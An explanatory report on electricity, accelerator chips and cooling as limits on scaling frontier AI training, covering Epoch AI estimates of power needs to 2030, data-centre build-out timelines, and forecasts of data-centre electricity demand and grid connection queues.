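# Power, chips and cooling as limits on frontier AI scaling, and how earlier computing bottlenecks shifted

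## What does a frontier AI model consume, and when is an input a bottleneck?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and usually among those that took the most computation to train. Most are now large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Computing on this scale takes electricity, specialised chips and cooling equipment. Demand for all three is rising fast because the computation behind frontier models grows about fivefold a year, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Analysts disagree about whether supply can keep up and which input would run short first. Earlier in the history of computing, storage, processing speed and access to memory were each the scarce input at some point.

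### What the chips do

Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model to answer a user is called inference. The unit of computation for both is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier training run at around 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation a second, that would take about 400 million years. A chatbot's reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP, so one training run uses about as much computation as a trillion replies. Companies use many times as much computation on experiments and models they never release as on the final training run.

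The chips that do this work are called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. A factory step called advanced packaging joins the two. Manufacturers mount accelerators in servers with ordinary processors (CPUs) and storage, and stack the servers in cabinets called racks. Network cables and switches link the racks into a cluster. The network matters because each accelerator handles only part of a training run and has to keep exchanging results with the rest.

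Accelerators differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a 2022 Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database divides a site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (a low-precision number format common in AI) by the H100's peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The unit counts only peak arithmetic, which suits training better than inference, where, as Epoch AI points out, the limit is often how fast memory can deliver data. Two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore serve quite different numbers of users. Jason Li's newer index, part of Epoch AI's *AI chips* series, also counts memory and chip-to-chip links. By that measure, the world's capacity for "agentic" inference, in which a model works through long tasks step by step, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

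### From the grid to the chip, and out again as heat

Electricity usually arrives at a data centre over a high-voltage line. Transformers in a substation beside the buildings lower the voltage, and smaller transformers lower it again on the way to the computer halls. Some developers also build power plants on site. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was to start with gas-fired generation and connect to the grid later for more power.

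Batteries and backup generators cover power interruptions. The generators usually burn diesel, and the plans for one data centre in Anthropic and Amazon's Project Rainier include 238 generators. Diesel is rarely the main power source, partly because US law sets major permitting requirements for any site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI estimates that diesel generators for a gigawatt-scale site could emit that much in a few hours.

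Inside the rack, power supplies convert incoming electricity to the low, steady voltages that chips need. One accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts. Racks in data centres that do other work commonly draw about 10 kilowatts.

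Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, and airflow cannot remove it fast enough from such a small space. Liquid coolant therefore flows through metal plates fixed to the chips, leaves the rack and passes its heat to a loop of water. A chiller, which works like a refrigerator, then moves the heat outdoors. Some sites release it through cooling towers, where part of the water evaporates, while others blow outside air over the chiller's coils and keep most of the water.

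The outdoor cooling equipment is visible in satellite images, and Epoch AI uses it to estimate how much computing happens inside. At one Google building in Omaha, its analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed almost the same figure.

### Where the power goes

Only part of the electricity that enters a site reaches the accelerators. In December 2025 Luke Emberson and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated that GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centres. Their method starts with the power rating of the GPUs and multiplies it up in stages:

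- by 1.53 for the rest of the server (CPUs, internal links, storage);
- by 1.14 for IT equipment outside the servers, such as network switches;
- by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

The product is 2.44, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs about 2,440 watts at the site's entrance. Worked out step by step, the shares are:

| Use | Watts per 1,000 W of GPU | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
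| GPUs | 1,000 | 41% |
| Rest of the server | 530 | 22% |
| Other IT equipment | 214 | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and losses | 698 | 29% |

The first three rows add up to the site's IT power, and all four add up to its facility power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead.

The last of the three multipliers, PUE, is the least certain. Emberson and Cottier averaged 1.44 for data centres above 30 megawatts and 1.35 for AI sites to get about 1.4, which they applied to a site at peak operation. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, model a much lower average of 1.145 for US facilities that served AI equipment in 2024, against 1.45 for all US data centres. Using 1.145 instead of 1.4 raises the GPUs' share to 50%. This is the low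 end of Ritchie's range in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, where GPUs can take 50 to 60% of the energy at the largest cloud companies' sites.

The gap exists partly because the two figures measure different things. A peak PUE describes a site at full load, possibly on a hot day that makes cooling harder, while an ordinary PUE is an average over a period such as a year. The 40% figure is therefore a better guide to how much power a developer must secure than to how much energy the site will use.

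### Reading a power figure

Gigawatts (GW) measure power at a given moment, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy over time. One gigawatt is enough for around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and supplies 8.76 TWh if sustained for a year. Data centres seldom use their full grid capacity continuously. Developers request enough to cover peak demand plus a margin, and Smith and colleagues put average use at around 50% of that capacity, because of spare equipment and maintenance. At that rate, a 1 GW connection delivers about 4.4 TWh a year. Press reports often give a site's size in gigawatts without specifying whether the figure refers to the grid connection, the facility power or the IT power, which can differ widely.

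A chip's actual power use can also differ from its rating. This rating, called thermal design power, is the most heat the chip should give off under any workload. Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW by multiplying these ratings by the number of chips and by 2.5 for overhead. The estimate assumes that all the chips run at full power at once.

How far a server's average power draw falls below its rating depends on its workload. Smith and colleagues assume that servers are 80% busy in training but only 20% busy in inference by 2030, since a company must size its inference fleet for the busiest hour. They also assume that an idle AI server still draws 20% of its rated power. On these assumptions, a rack rated at 100 kilowatts that draws full power whenever it is working would average 84 kilowatts in training and 36 in inference. The assumptions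 are uncertain. Some industry experts told the Berkeley team that idle draw could reach 50% of the rating in commercial use, while a hardware architect at a large chip company supported the 20% figure.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million chip-hours on H100s rated at 700 watts each. Other hardware raises the power draw to 2.03 times that of the chips alone, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.2. At full rating, the run would have used about 420 gigawatt-hours (0.42 TWh), but average draw in training is typically about three quarters of the peak, which lowers the estimate to about 310 gigawatt-hours. The run also cost about $490 million and used about 750 million litres of water, part of it at the gas plants that supplied the electricity. These estimates rest on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI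 says are often vague.

### When one input holds up the rest

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage sets the rate of growth, so that more of the other inputs adds little. The idea is easiest to see where inputs go together in fixed proportion. Suppose that every 400 accelerators need 1 megawatt of facility power and cooling equipment to match, which is close to the ratio in the table above. A developer has:

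- 40,000 accelerators;
- 70 megawatts of power, enough for 28,000 accelerators;
- cooling for a 90-megawatt site, enough for 36,000.

The cluster can run only 28,000 accelerators, the smallest of the three numbers, so 12,000 stay switched off. If the developer buys 10,000 more, 22,000 stay off. If it instead obtains another 20 megawatts, it can run 36,000 accelerators before cooling becomes the limit.

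Real proportions are less rigid, because a shortage of one input gives people a reason to use less of it. If the same developer lowered its PUE from 1.4 to 1.2, its 70 megawatts would power about 32,700 accelerators, a sixth more than before. It could also replace its chips with newer ones, since leading designs do about 40% more work per unit of energy each year, according to Epoch AI.

A shortage can delay growth, make it more expensive or stop it, depending on the developer's options. In the example, the shortage causes a delay if the utility offers the extra 20 megawatts in three years and the developer waits. If the developer installs gas turbines now instead, it pays more for each unit of electricity. The shortage is a hard ceiling only if neither waiting nor paying more would bring more power.

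A rise in an input's price matters in proportion to that input's share of the total cost, and electricity's share is small. At the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes, the electricity for training Grok 4 cost between $25 million and $62 million, or 5 to 13% of the total. Doubling the price of power would have added the same amount again, which would hardly have stopped the run. A rise in chip prices would matter more, because chips and the computing time on them make up 54 to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies that give a breakdown, according to Epoch AI. Even then, buyers can adjust, for instance by moving to smaller models.

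Delay can put a data centre behind its competitors because other sites keep growing in the meantime. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page reports that the IT power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a site designed to match the largest one will have only half the record power if it opens ten months late. The site still adds the planned capacity, but a competitor may reach that scale first.

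### Signs that an input is the bottleneck

**Idle stock of the other inputs** is the most direct evidence of which input is the bottleneck. A stock of finished accelerators sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity suggests that power is the bottleneck, while empty data halls with live power connections suggest that chips are. Companies have little reason to publicise either situation, so outsiders tend to learn of it late.

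A rising price can indicate that an input is a bottleneck. Epoch AI notes that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) prices jumped in early 2026 as demand exceeded supply. But a general boom raises all prices together, so an input's price needs to be compared with those of other inputs. Prices are a poor guide where a regulator sets them, as is common for grid connections.

**Lengthening queues** can be a sign of a bottleneck where the price cannot rise, because buyers have to wait. Ostrovsky reports that a lack of grid connections has held up AI companies and that they have turned to on-site gas generation. This workaround is also a sign, because few companies would build a power plant if they could easily connect to the grid. However, a queue's length can overstate demand, because a developer can apply in several places for a single project.

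An input can also be indispensable without being scarce. An accelerator cannot work without HBM, advanced packaging and a processor made on an advanced production line. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and of CoWoS, the leading form of advanced packaging, but a far smaller share of advanced processor production. If they want more processors, they can outbid the makers of phones and laptops for factory time. They have almost nobody left to outbid for HBM, so more supply has to come from new production.

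## What would it take to keep scaling to 2030?

In August 2024 Epoch AI published the fullest comparison so far of the limits on training. It examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year, and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Such a run would use 10,000 times the computation behind GPT-4, an increase about as large as the one from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. The forecast covered technical feasibility and mostly left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

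### Four limits on the largest run

For each constraint, the analysts estimated the supply in 2030 and the largest training run that supply would allow. They assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one developer can obtain 10 to 40% of the available power and chips.

| Constraint | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
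| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | minimum time per training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Developers could run out of training data, because larger models need larger datasets. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch AI expected that to grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio could roughly triple the total. Estimates of the usable supply vary widely because it is unclear how much of this material is good enough, how many times a model can usefully train on it, and how many tokens (the small units into which models divide data) it would yield. AI-generated text could add more, though Epoch AI called this speculative.

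The latency wall limits how fast a model can be trained. Each layer of a model needs the results of the one before, so every training step takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. Developers can compensate by processing more data in each step, but past a certain point the extra data improves the model less and less. Larger models then need more sequential steps, which eventually take longer than the time available for a run.

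The ranking of power first and chips second comes from the central estimates, but most of the ranges overlap. If usable data were at the bottom of its range, for example, it would stop growth at 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, below the lowest estimate for chips. Only the latency range lies entirely above the projected run.

A power shortage would delay growth and make it more expensive, while the latency wall is closer to a fixed limit. Epoch AI thought that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity with three to five years' notice, and that the power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs it served. Buying more chips would not remove the latency wall. Getting past it would take faster communication between chips, a different network layout or better ways to train on large batches.

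### From 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 H100 chips over 72 days, using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At about 1,700 watts per chip, including overhead, the cluster needed about 27 megawatts.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. If nothing else changed, it would need 136 GW, more than a quarter of the 477 GW that US power plants produced on average in 2023. Epoch AI expected three changes to bring this down:

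- Chips would do 4 times as much work per watt by 2030, since efficiency had improved by about 1.28 times a year since 2010.
- Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic would double the work per watt, because an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second.
- Runs would last 3 times as long, in line with a 20% yearly increase since 2010. Llama's 72 days would become about 216.

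Multiplying these factors gives 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 208 times Llama's power, or 5.7 GW, which Epoch AI rounded to 6. Longer runs reduce the power needed but not the total energy used.

The result depends heavily on each factor, as a recalculation with one of them removed shows:

| What fails to happen | Power needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all three changes occur | 5.7 GW |
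| Training stays in 16-bit arithmetic | 11 GW |
| Runs stay at 72 days | 17 GW |
| Chips become no more efficient | 23 GW |
| None of the three changes occurs | 136 GW |

In August 2025, Epoch AI and the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) projected that the largest training run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. The older figure of 6 GW falls in the lower part of that range. If a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needed 16 GW, the three changes together would cut power needs by a factor of about 8.5 instead of 24.

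In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the power available for one training run in 2030 would be only slightly higher than the 6 GW of demand. It assumed that US data-centre capacity would grow by 15% a year to 90 GW in 2030, and that other uses would take 60 GW. The best-supplied company might control a third of the remaining 30 GW and devote 80% of its share to one run. That gives about 8 GW spread over several sites, while a single campus would offer at most about 5 GW. A 6 GW system would cost about $180 billion at the $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power that Epoch AI estimated in November 2025.

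### Is growth on course?

Grok 4 is the largest training run whose size is publicly known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. When it was released in July 2025, it was about five times as large as it needed to be for growth of fourfold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Getting from Grok 4 to that size would take a 400-fold increase over five and a half years, or about threefold a year.

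Supply is growing slightly more slowly than that. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity chipmakers add worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Some signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 measured total capacity and included the 2023 surge.

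New capacity growing 2.5 times a year can still be enough if training runs also keep lengthening by 20% a year, because training compute would then grow 3 times a year (2.5 × 1.2). This assumes that the largest run keeps the same share of the world's chips. There is little slack. If new capacity grew only 2 times a year, training compute would grow 2.4 times a year and reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the first half of 2032, about a year and a half later than at the faster rate.

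The 2024 model underestimated how fast AI data centres would obtain power. Its central case had AI capacity in North America growing by 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023, which gives less than 10 GW by the end of 2026. The 99 AI sites in Epoch AI's incomplete database, most of them in the United States, had 15.7 GW of IT power in late November 2026. Power could still be scarce, because demand has also grown quickly.

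The market-share assumption, that a single run gets 26% of all US AI capacity, looks too generous so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Their share would have to rise considerably for one of them to reach the model's central case.

### The largest sites

Single sites have grown faster than the world total. In June 2026 Ben Cottier of Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one data centre had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The trend is based on about ten record-holding sites, whose capacities are estimates. When Cottier varied the data at random within their likely errors, most of the growth rates fell between factors of 2.3 and 5.1 a year.

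Epoch AI reports that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months, which is growth of about 2.3 times a year. Dividing the 3.3-fold yearly growth in computing by 2.3 gives a yearly gain in computing per watt of about 1.4 times, compared with the 1.28 assumed in 2024. Over six years, this compounds to a factor of 7.5 instead of 4, which would lower the 6 GW estimate to about 3 GW.

The 1.4 figure depends on which sites are compared. Google's Papillion site, which held the record in August 2024, had about 340 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Colossus 2, built by xAI (now SpaceXAI) in Memphis, had about 1,180 in late November 2026. That is a gain of 1.7 times a year. The gain is only 1.3 times a year if the comparison starts from Colossus 1, which had about 720 per megawatt in February 2025. Papillion is the less typical starting point, because Google mostly runs its own TPUs, while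 Colossus 1 and 2 both use Nvidia chips.

These numbers allow a new estimate of the power needed. The 2024 calculation implies a cluster of about 13 million H100-equivalents (Llama's 16,000 chips times 5,000, divided by 2 for 8-bit arithmetic and by 3 for longer runs). Colossus 2, the largest site, had 1.475 million in late November 2026. At its efficiency, 13 million would need about 11 GW of IT power. A 216-day run would have to start by spring 2030 to finish that year. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 each year until then, the cluster would need about 3.5 GW. Cooling and electrical losses would raise this to 4 to 5 GW, near the bottom of the range from Epoch AI and EPRI.

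No site of that size is under construction yet. The largest listed in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which is planned to have 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. If the record for IT power at a single site kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's 1,246 MW, it would reach about 4,300 MW by then.

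Growth in computing capacity also looks likely to pause. In June Cottier expected no site to exceed Colossus 2 by much until the second half of 2027, when the QTS Cedar Rapids campus in Iowa and then Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana would bring the capacity of the largest site back towards its trend. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* reports that on 30 October 2026 the institute cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.25 million. The return to trend now depends mostly on Hyperion, which Cottier expected to have 3.7 million in January 2028. After that, the capacity of the largest site would have to grow by a factor of only about 1.7 a year to reach 13 million by spring 2030.

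The list of planned sites probably understates what will exist by 2029, because Epoch AI includes a project only once construction has started. Counting every announced project would overstate it. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW publicly announced since early 2021, but many are still only proposals. If no single site is large enough in time, a developer could try to train across several.

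### What outsiders cannot see

The companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 have not published how much computation they used in training, so the capacity figures above give only an upper bound. If Colossus 2 ran a single job for 100 days at 30% of its peak speed, it could perform about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 15 times as much as Grok 4. The path to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP requires a run only about a tenth that size by the end of 2026.

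Actual training runs may be much smaller. Epoch AI warns that the largest data centre is not necessarily the largest training cluster, since operators can divide a site among many jobs. Cottier's data list SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Training compute may therefore have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, or its growth may have slowed while companies used their new chips for inference and experiments.

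### Will longer lead times slow growth?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in computing would slow even without a hard shortage, because larger projects take longer. Investors do not know what a much larger system will earn, so they expand in steps and look at the results of each before paying for the next. Each step has a longer lead time (the time between ordering something and being able to use it), as a developer's investment grows:

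| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to 30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

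The essay derives a rule from these figures that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to lead times. It applies the rule to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and was expanding it about 2.2 times a year. At that pace, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035 and lower average growth to roughly 1.5 times a year. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of their chips. The essay presents the size of the effect as less certain than its direction, and its caveats use eight months per tenfold increase.

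SpaceXAI's two sites in Memphis fit the rule well, though one pair of sites is weak evidence. Colossus 1 took 122 days to build and opened with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million by the summer of 2026, roughly 16 to 18 months after construction began. It took about a year longer than Colossus 1 to reach eleven times the computing capacity.

Across the sites Epoch AI tracked in November 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and some of those times were projections. Epoch AI (2025) summarized the finding in its newsletter as showing that two years or less is possible. These times are approximate because Epoch AI dates the start from visible land clearing or permits and, by default, assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished. They exclude planning and fundraising before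 construction, so the full lead time is longer.

In the same month Epoch AI forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. Its later estimates of IT power, multiplied by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and losses, show how they fared:

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.1 GW from late March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.1 to 1.3 GW by early September |
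| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | 0.8 to 0.9 GW in late November |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.8 to 0.9 GW in late November |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 1.0 to 1.2 GW from 1 November |

All five sites were late. New Carlisle missed its date by about two months and Abilene by about four, while Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus were still short of 1 GW more than half a year after theirs. Even forecasts a few weeks ahead could be too optimistic. In June 2026, Cottier's data showed New Carlisle reaching 820,000 H100-equivalents within days, but the updates page records it reaching that level on 19 October. The delays were months long on projects that take one to three years, and the sites kept growing in the meantime.

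The slowdown is not yet visible in spending. In November 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on computing was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 2025 essay uses the stock of computing, which is a different measure, but spending that triples each year is hard to reconcile with a slowdown that has already begun. New chip factories have the longest lead times in the table, but those apply only at far higher levels of investment.

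The argument also depends on investors waiting for results. If they start the next site before the current one is finished, longer lead times make each investment riskier but don't necessarily slow growth. Builders are already doing this. Work on Fairwater Wisconsin and Hyperion was under way while Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus were still short of 1 GW. The 2025 essay gave Hyperion as an example of a long lead time, with more than 1.5 GW expected in late 2029 or 2030. But by November 2026, Epoch AI projected 1.6 GW of IT power there in 2028.

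## How much electricity do AI data centres use, and how much are they expected to need?

Data centres worldwide used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% from 415 TWh in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The 2025 total is equivalent to an average draw of about 55 GW. Both totals include data centres that store files, stream video and run company software, so AI accounts for only part of each.

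Data centres use a larger share of electricity in the United States than in the world as a whole. In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, up from 1.9% in 2018. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) gives a current share of 4 to 5%.

### How analysts arrive at these figures

Nobody meters data centres as a group, so these totals are estimates. The IEA and the Berkeley team both estimate how many servers are in use from manufacturers' shipments and how long operators keep the machines. They multiply this by the average power draw of each type of server, add storage and network equipment, and multiply by a PUE to include cooling and electrical losses. An error at any step affects the total. For example, assuming that servers draw 60% of their rated power when they actually draw 45%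 would overestimate their electricity use by a third.

Epoch AI puts AI's power capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, assuming that every chip sold runs at full power. Running at 30 GW for a whole year would use 263 TWh, more than half of the IEA's total for all data centres. Actual use must have been well below this, partly because many chips arrived during the year. If AI capacity doubled over 2025, in line with the growth in data-centre power needs that Ostrovsky reports, it averaged about 22 GW over the year.

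Under the Berkeley assumptions described earlier, AI racks draw an average of 36% of their rated power during inference and 84% during training. Applying these percentages to 22 GW gives 68 to 159 TWh, which would have been 14 to 33% of data-centre electricity use in 2025.

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025), the physicist and energy analyst Amory Lovins cites two figures for AI's share, about a quarter of data-centre use in one passage and 11% of the global total for 2025 in another. A quarter fits the range above. The 11% figure would be right only if AI chips averaged about 28% of their rated power, which is less than the Berkeley figure for inference. Accelerators also run older kinds of AI, such as photo sorting, so the share for language models is smaller than the share for AI as a whole.

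### Forecasts to 2030

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts the capacity of the world's data centres at 120 GW and projects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Three quarters of the new capacity would serve AI. If data centres draw half of the combined 240 GW on average, they will use about 1,050 TWh in 2030, a little over twice as much as in 2025.

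451 Research's *Power scarcity for US data centers requires creative thinking, off-grid solutions* (2025), commissioned by the turbine maker GE Vernova, gives a much higher forecast. It projects that data centres will use an additional 1,084 TWh a year by 2030, with use growing 13% a year. Those two numbers imply that data centres already used about 1,290 TWh in 2025, over two and a half times the IEA's figure. The growth rate is lower than the 17% a year needed to get from 485 to 1,050 TWh, so most of the disagreement is about how much electricity data centres use today, or what counts as a data centre.

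The same problem affects US forecasts. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* forecasts that consumption will double from 366 TWh in 2025 to 728 TWh in 2030. EPRI estimates that data centres currently use 4 to 5% of US electricity, which is only about 170 to 210 TWh, so the S&P forecast starts from roughly twice as much.

Other forecasters use different units:

- Moody's expects US data centres to use upwards of 426 TWh by 2030, according to TechRadar's *America is building data centers*.
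- The high case in Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) reaches 14% of US generation.
- McKinsey's model reaches 121 GW of IT power, as reported in ITPro's *Analysts ponder whether big tech is 'overbuilding' as AI infrastructure projects accelerate*.

The table converts them to TWh, assuming that total US electricity use grows by 2% a year to about 4,600 TWh in 2030.

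| Forecaster | Forecast for 2030 | Approximate TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, in TechRadar | 426 TWh | 430 |
| EPRI, low to high | 9 to 17% of US electricity | 410 to 780 |
| Rhodium Group, high case | 14% of US generation | 640 |
| S&P Global | 728 TWh | 730 |
| McKinsey, in ITPro | 121 GW of IT power | 640 to 1,270 |

**Utilisation** explains the wide range in the last row. With a PUE of 1.2, 121 GW of IT equipment running at full capacity all year would use 1,270 TWh. At an average of half capacity, it would use 640 TWh, less than S&P Global expects. A forecast in gigawatts can therefore seem much higher than one in terawatt-hours, even when both assume the same number of data centres.

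Forecasts that count equipment depend most on chip shipments. The Berkeley team's December 2024 report projected that data centres would use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity in 2028. Much of that range came from uncertainty about how many AI servers manufacturers would ship, and the rest from uncertainty about how operators would run and cool them.

Efficiency has a less predictable effect. A lower PUE reduces the power a site needs for the same computing, but more efficient chips may not reduce electricity use, because a developer with a fixed grid connection can use the spare power for more computing. McKinsey expects efficiency to slow the growth in demand mainly after 2030, when operators replace old chips in existing buildings and construct fewer new buildings.

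**The share of projects assumed to be built** matters most when forecasters work from lists of sites. EPRI, for example, based its scenarios on operating capacity, construction in progress and announced plans. This assumption can change the forecast severalfold, as in PJM, the grid that covers 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counts 78 GW of committed data-centre load there, according to ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expected PJM to have 31 GW of data-centre capacity in 2030, including existing capacity.

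Forecasters have mostly been raising their estimates of data centre power demand. EPRI's new range for 2030 is 60% higher than its previous one. BloombergNEF raised its US forecast for 2035 by 36% in seven months, to 106 GW, according to ITPro's *US data center power demand forecast to hit 106GW by 2035*. Some of the increase reflects data centres that now exist, and some reflects announcements, which cost developers very little.

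### Why connection requests overstate demand

In Britain, applications from large electricity users to connect to the grid rose from 41 GW to 125 GW in under a year. Britain's peak demand is roughly 45 GW. John Howells of the property firm Newmark, speaking on TLT's *Data Centres, Grid Reform And The Race For Power*, estimated that the data-centre sector was growing by 18 to 20% a year. He thought it would grow faster without limits on planning and grid connections, but hardly fast enough to triple in under a year.

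Much of a grid connection queue consists of duplicate requests. Developers apply in several places to see which site gets power first, according to McKinsey. Others don't plan to build anything and want to get a connection so they can sell the site to a richer company. Even a serious applicant asks for the most power the site might need. Suppose a company wants one 500 MW data centre and applies in four places. The queue grows by 2,000 MW, but only 500 MW gets built. If the data centre runs at half capacity on average, it uses 250 MW, an eighth of the amount in the queue.

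Utilities know that some data-centre requests are speculative but seem to underestimate how many. In a survey by Capgemini (2026), two thirds of electricity executives believed that around 19% of data-centre requests never materialise. If that share held for the British queue, about 100 GW would still go ahead, more than doubling the country's peak demand. More than three quarters of the executives said that speculative requests made it hard to forecast demand.

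In Texas, data centres have requested far more grid power than they are expected to add this year. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for 99 GW of new load by February 2025, up from 41 GW a year earlier, according to Lovins. Data centres accounted for 41 GW of the 99 GW. S&P Global (2026) expects the grid power used by Texas data centres to grow by 36% this year, to 13.5 GW, an increase of about 3.6 GW. If they added the same amount every year, connecting 41 GW would take over eleven years.

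Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, consulted in 2026 on reforming the queue for large users' grid connections. Broadly, it wants developers to commit money and show that their projects are ready before they can hold a place. Deposits discourage duplicate applications because a company that applies in four places has to tie up four deposits. They work less well against the largest technology companies, which may be willing to put down four deposits to get power a year earlier.

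BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) compares these methods with others used elsewhere. It describes minimum readiness requirements as simple to impose and easy for developers to meet. Texas has tried assessing applications in batches, but BloombergNEF found no evidence yet that this helps.

### Will the planned sites be built?

Lovins argued in May 2025 that many proposed data centres would never be built, and that utilities risked spending hundreds of billions of dollars on power plants and grids for them. He noted that forecasts had soared, but US grid electricity use fell in 2023 and rose by only 2% in 2024, when data centres' share went from 4.4% to 4.5%. He thought forecasters had extrapolated from a few hotspots such as Northern Virginia, where contracts for new data centres totalled 40 GW, about eight times the load of existing ones.

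He also thought AI's future electricity demand was impossible to know, because it depends on how much AI people will pay for and how much electricity each use will take, and the two uncertainties multiply. He estimated that technical efficiency quadruples roughly every year. He accepted that data centres could plausibly account for a quarter of the growth in US electricity use this decade, though forecasts often put their share at half to three quarters.

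Lovins's main concern was who would pay if the forecasts were wrong, since a utility can spread the cost of an unneeded power plant over all its customers. He proposed that state regulators make developers guarantee their payments for power with bonds or insurance. Insurers would then have to price the risk that a data centre fails.

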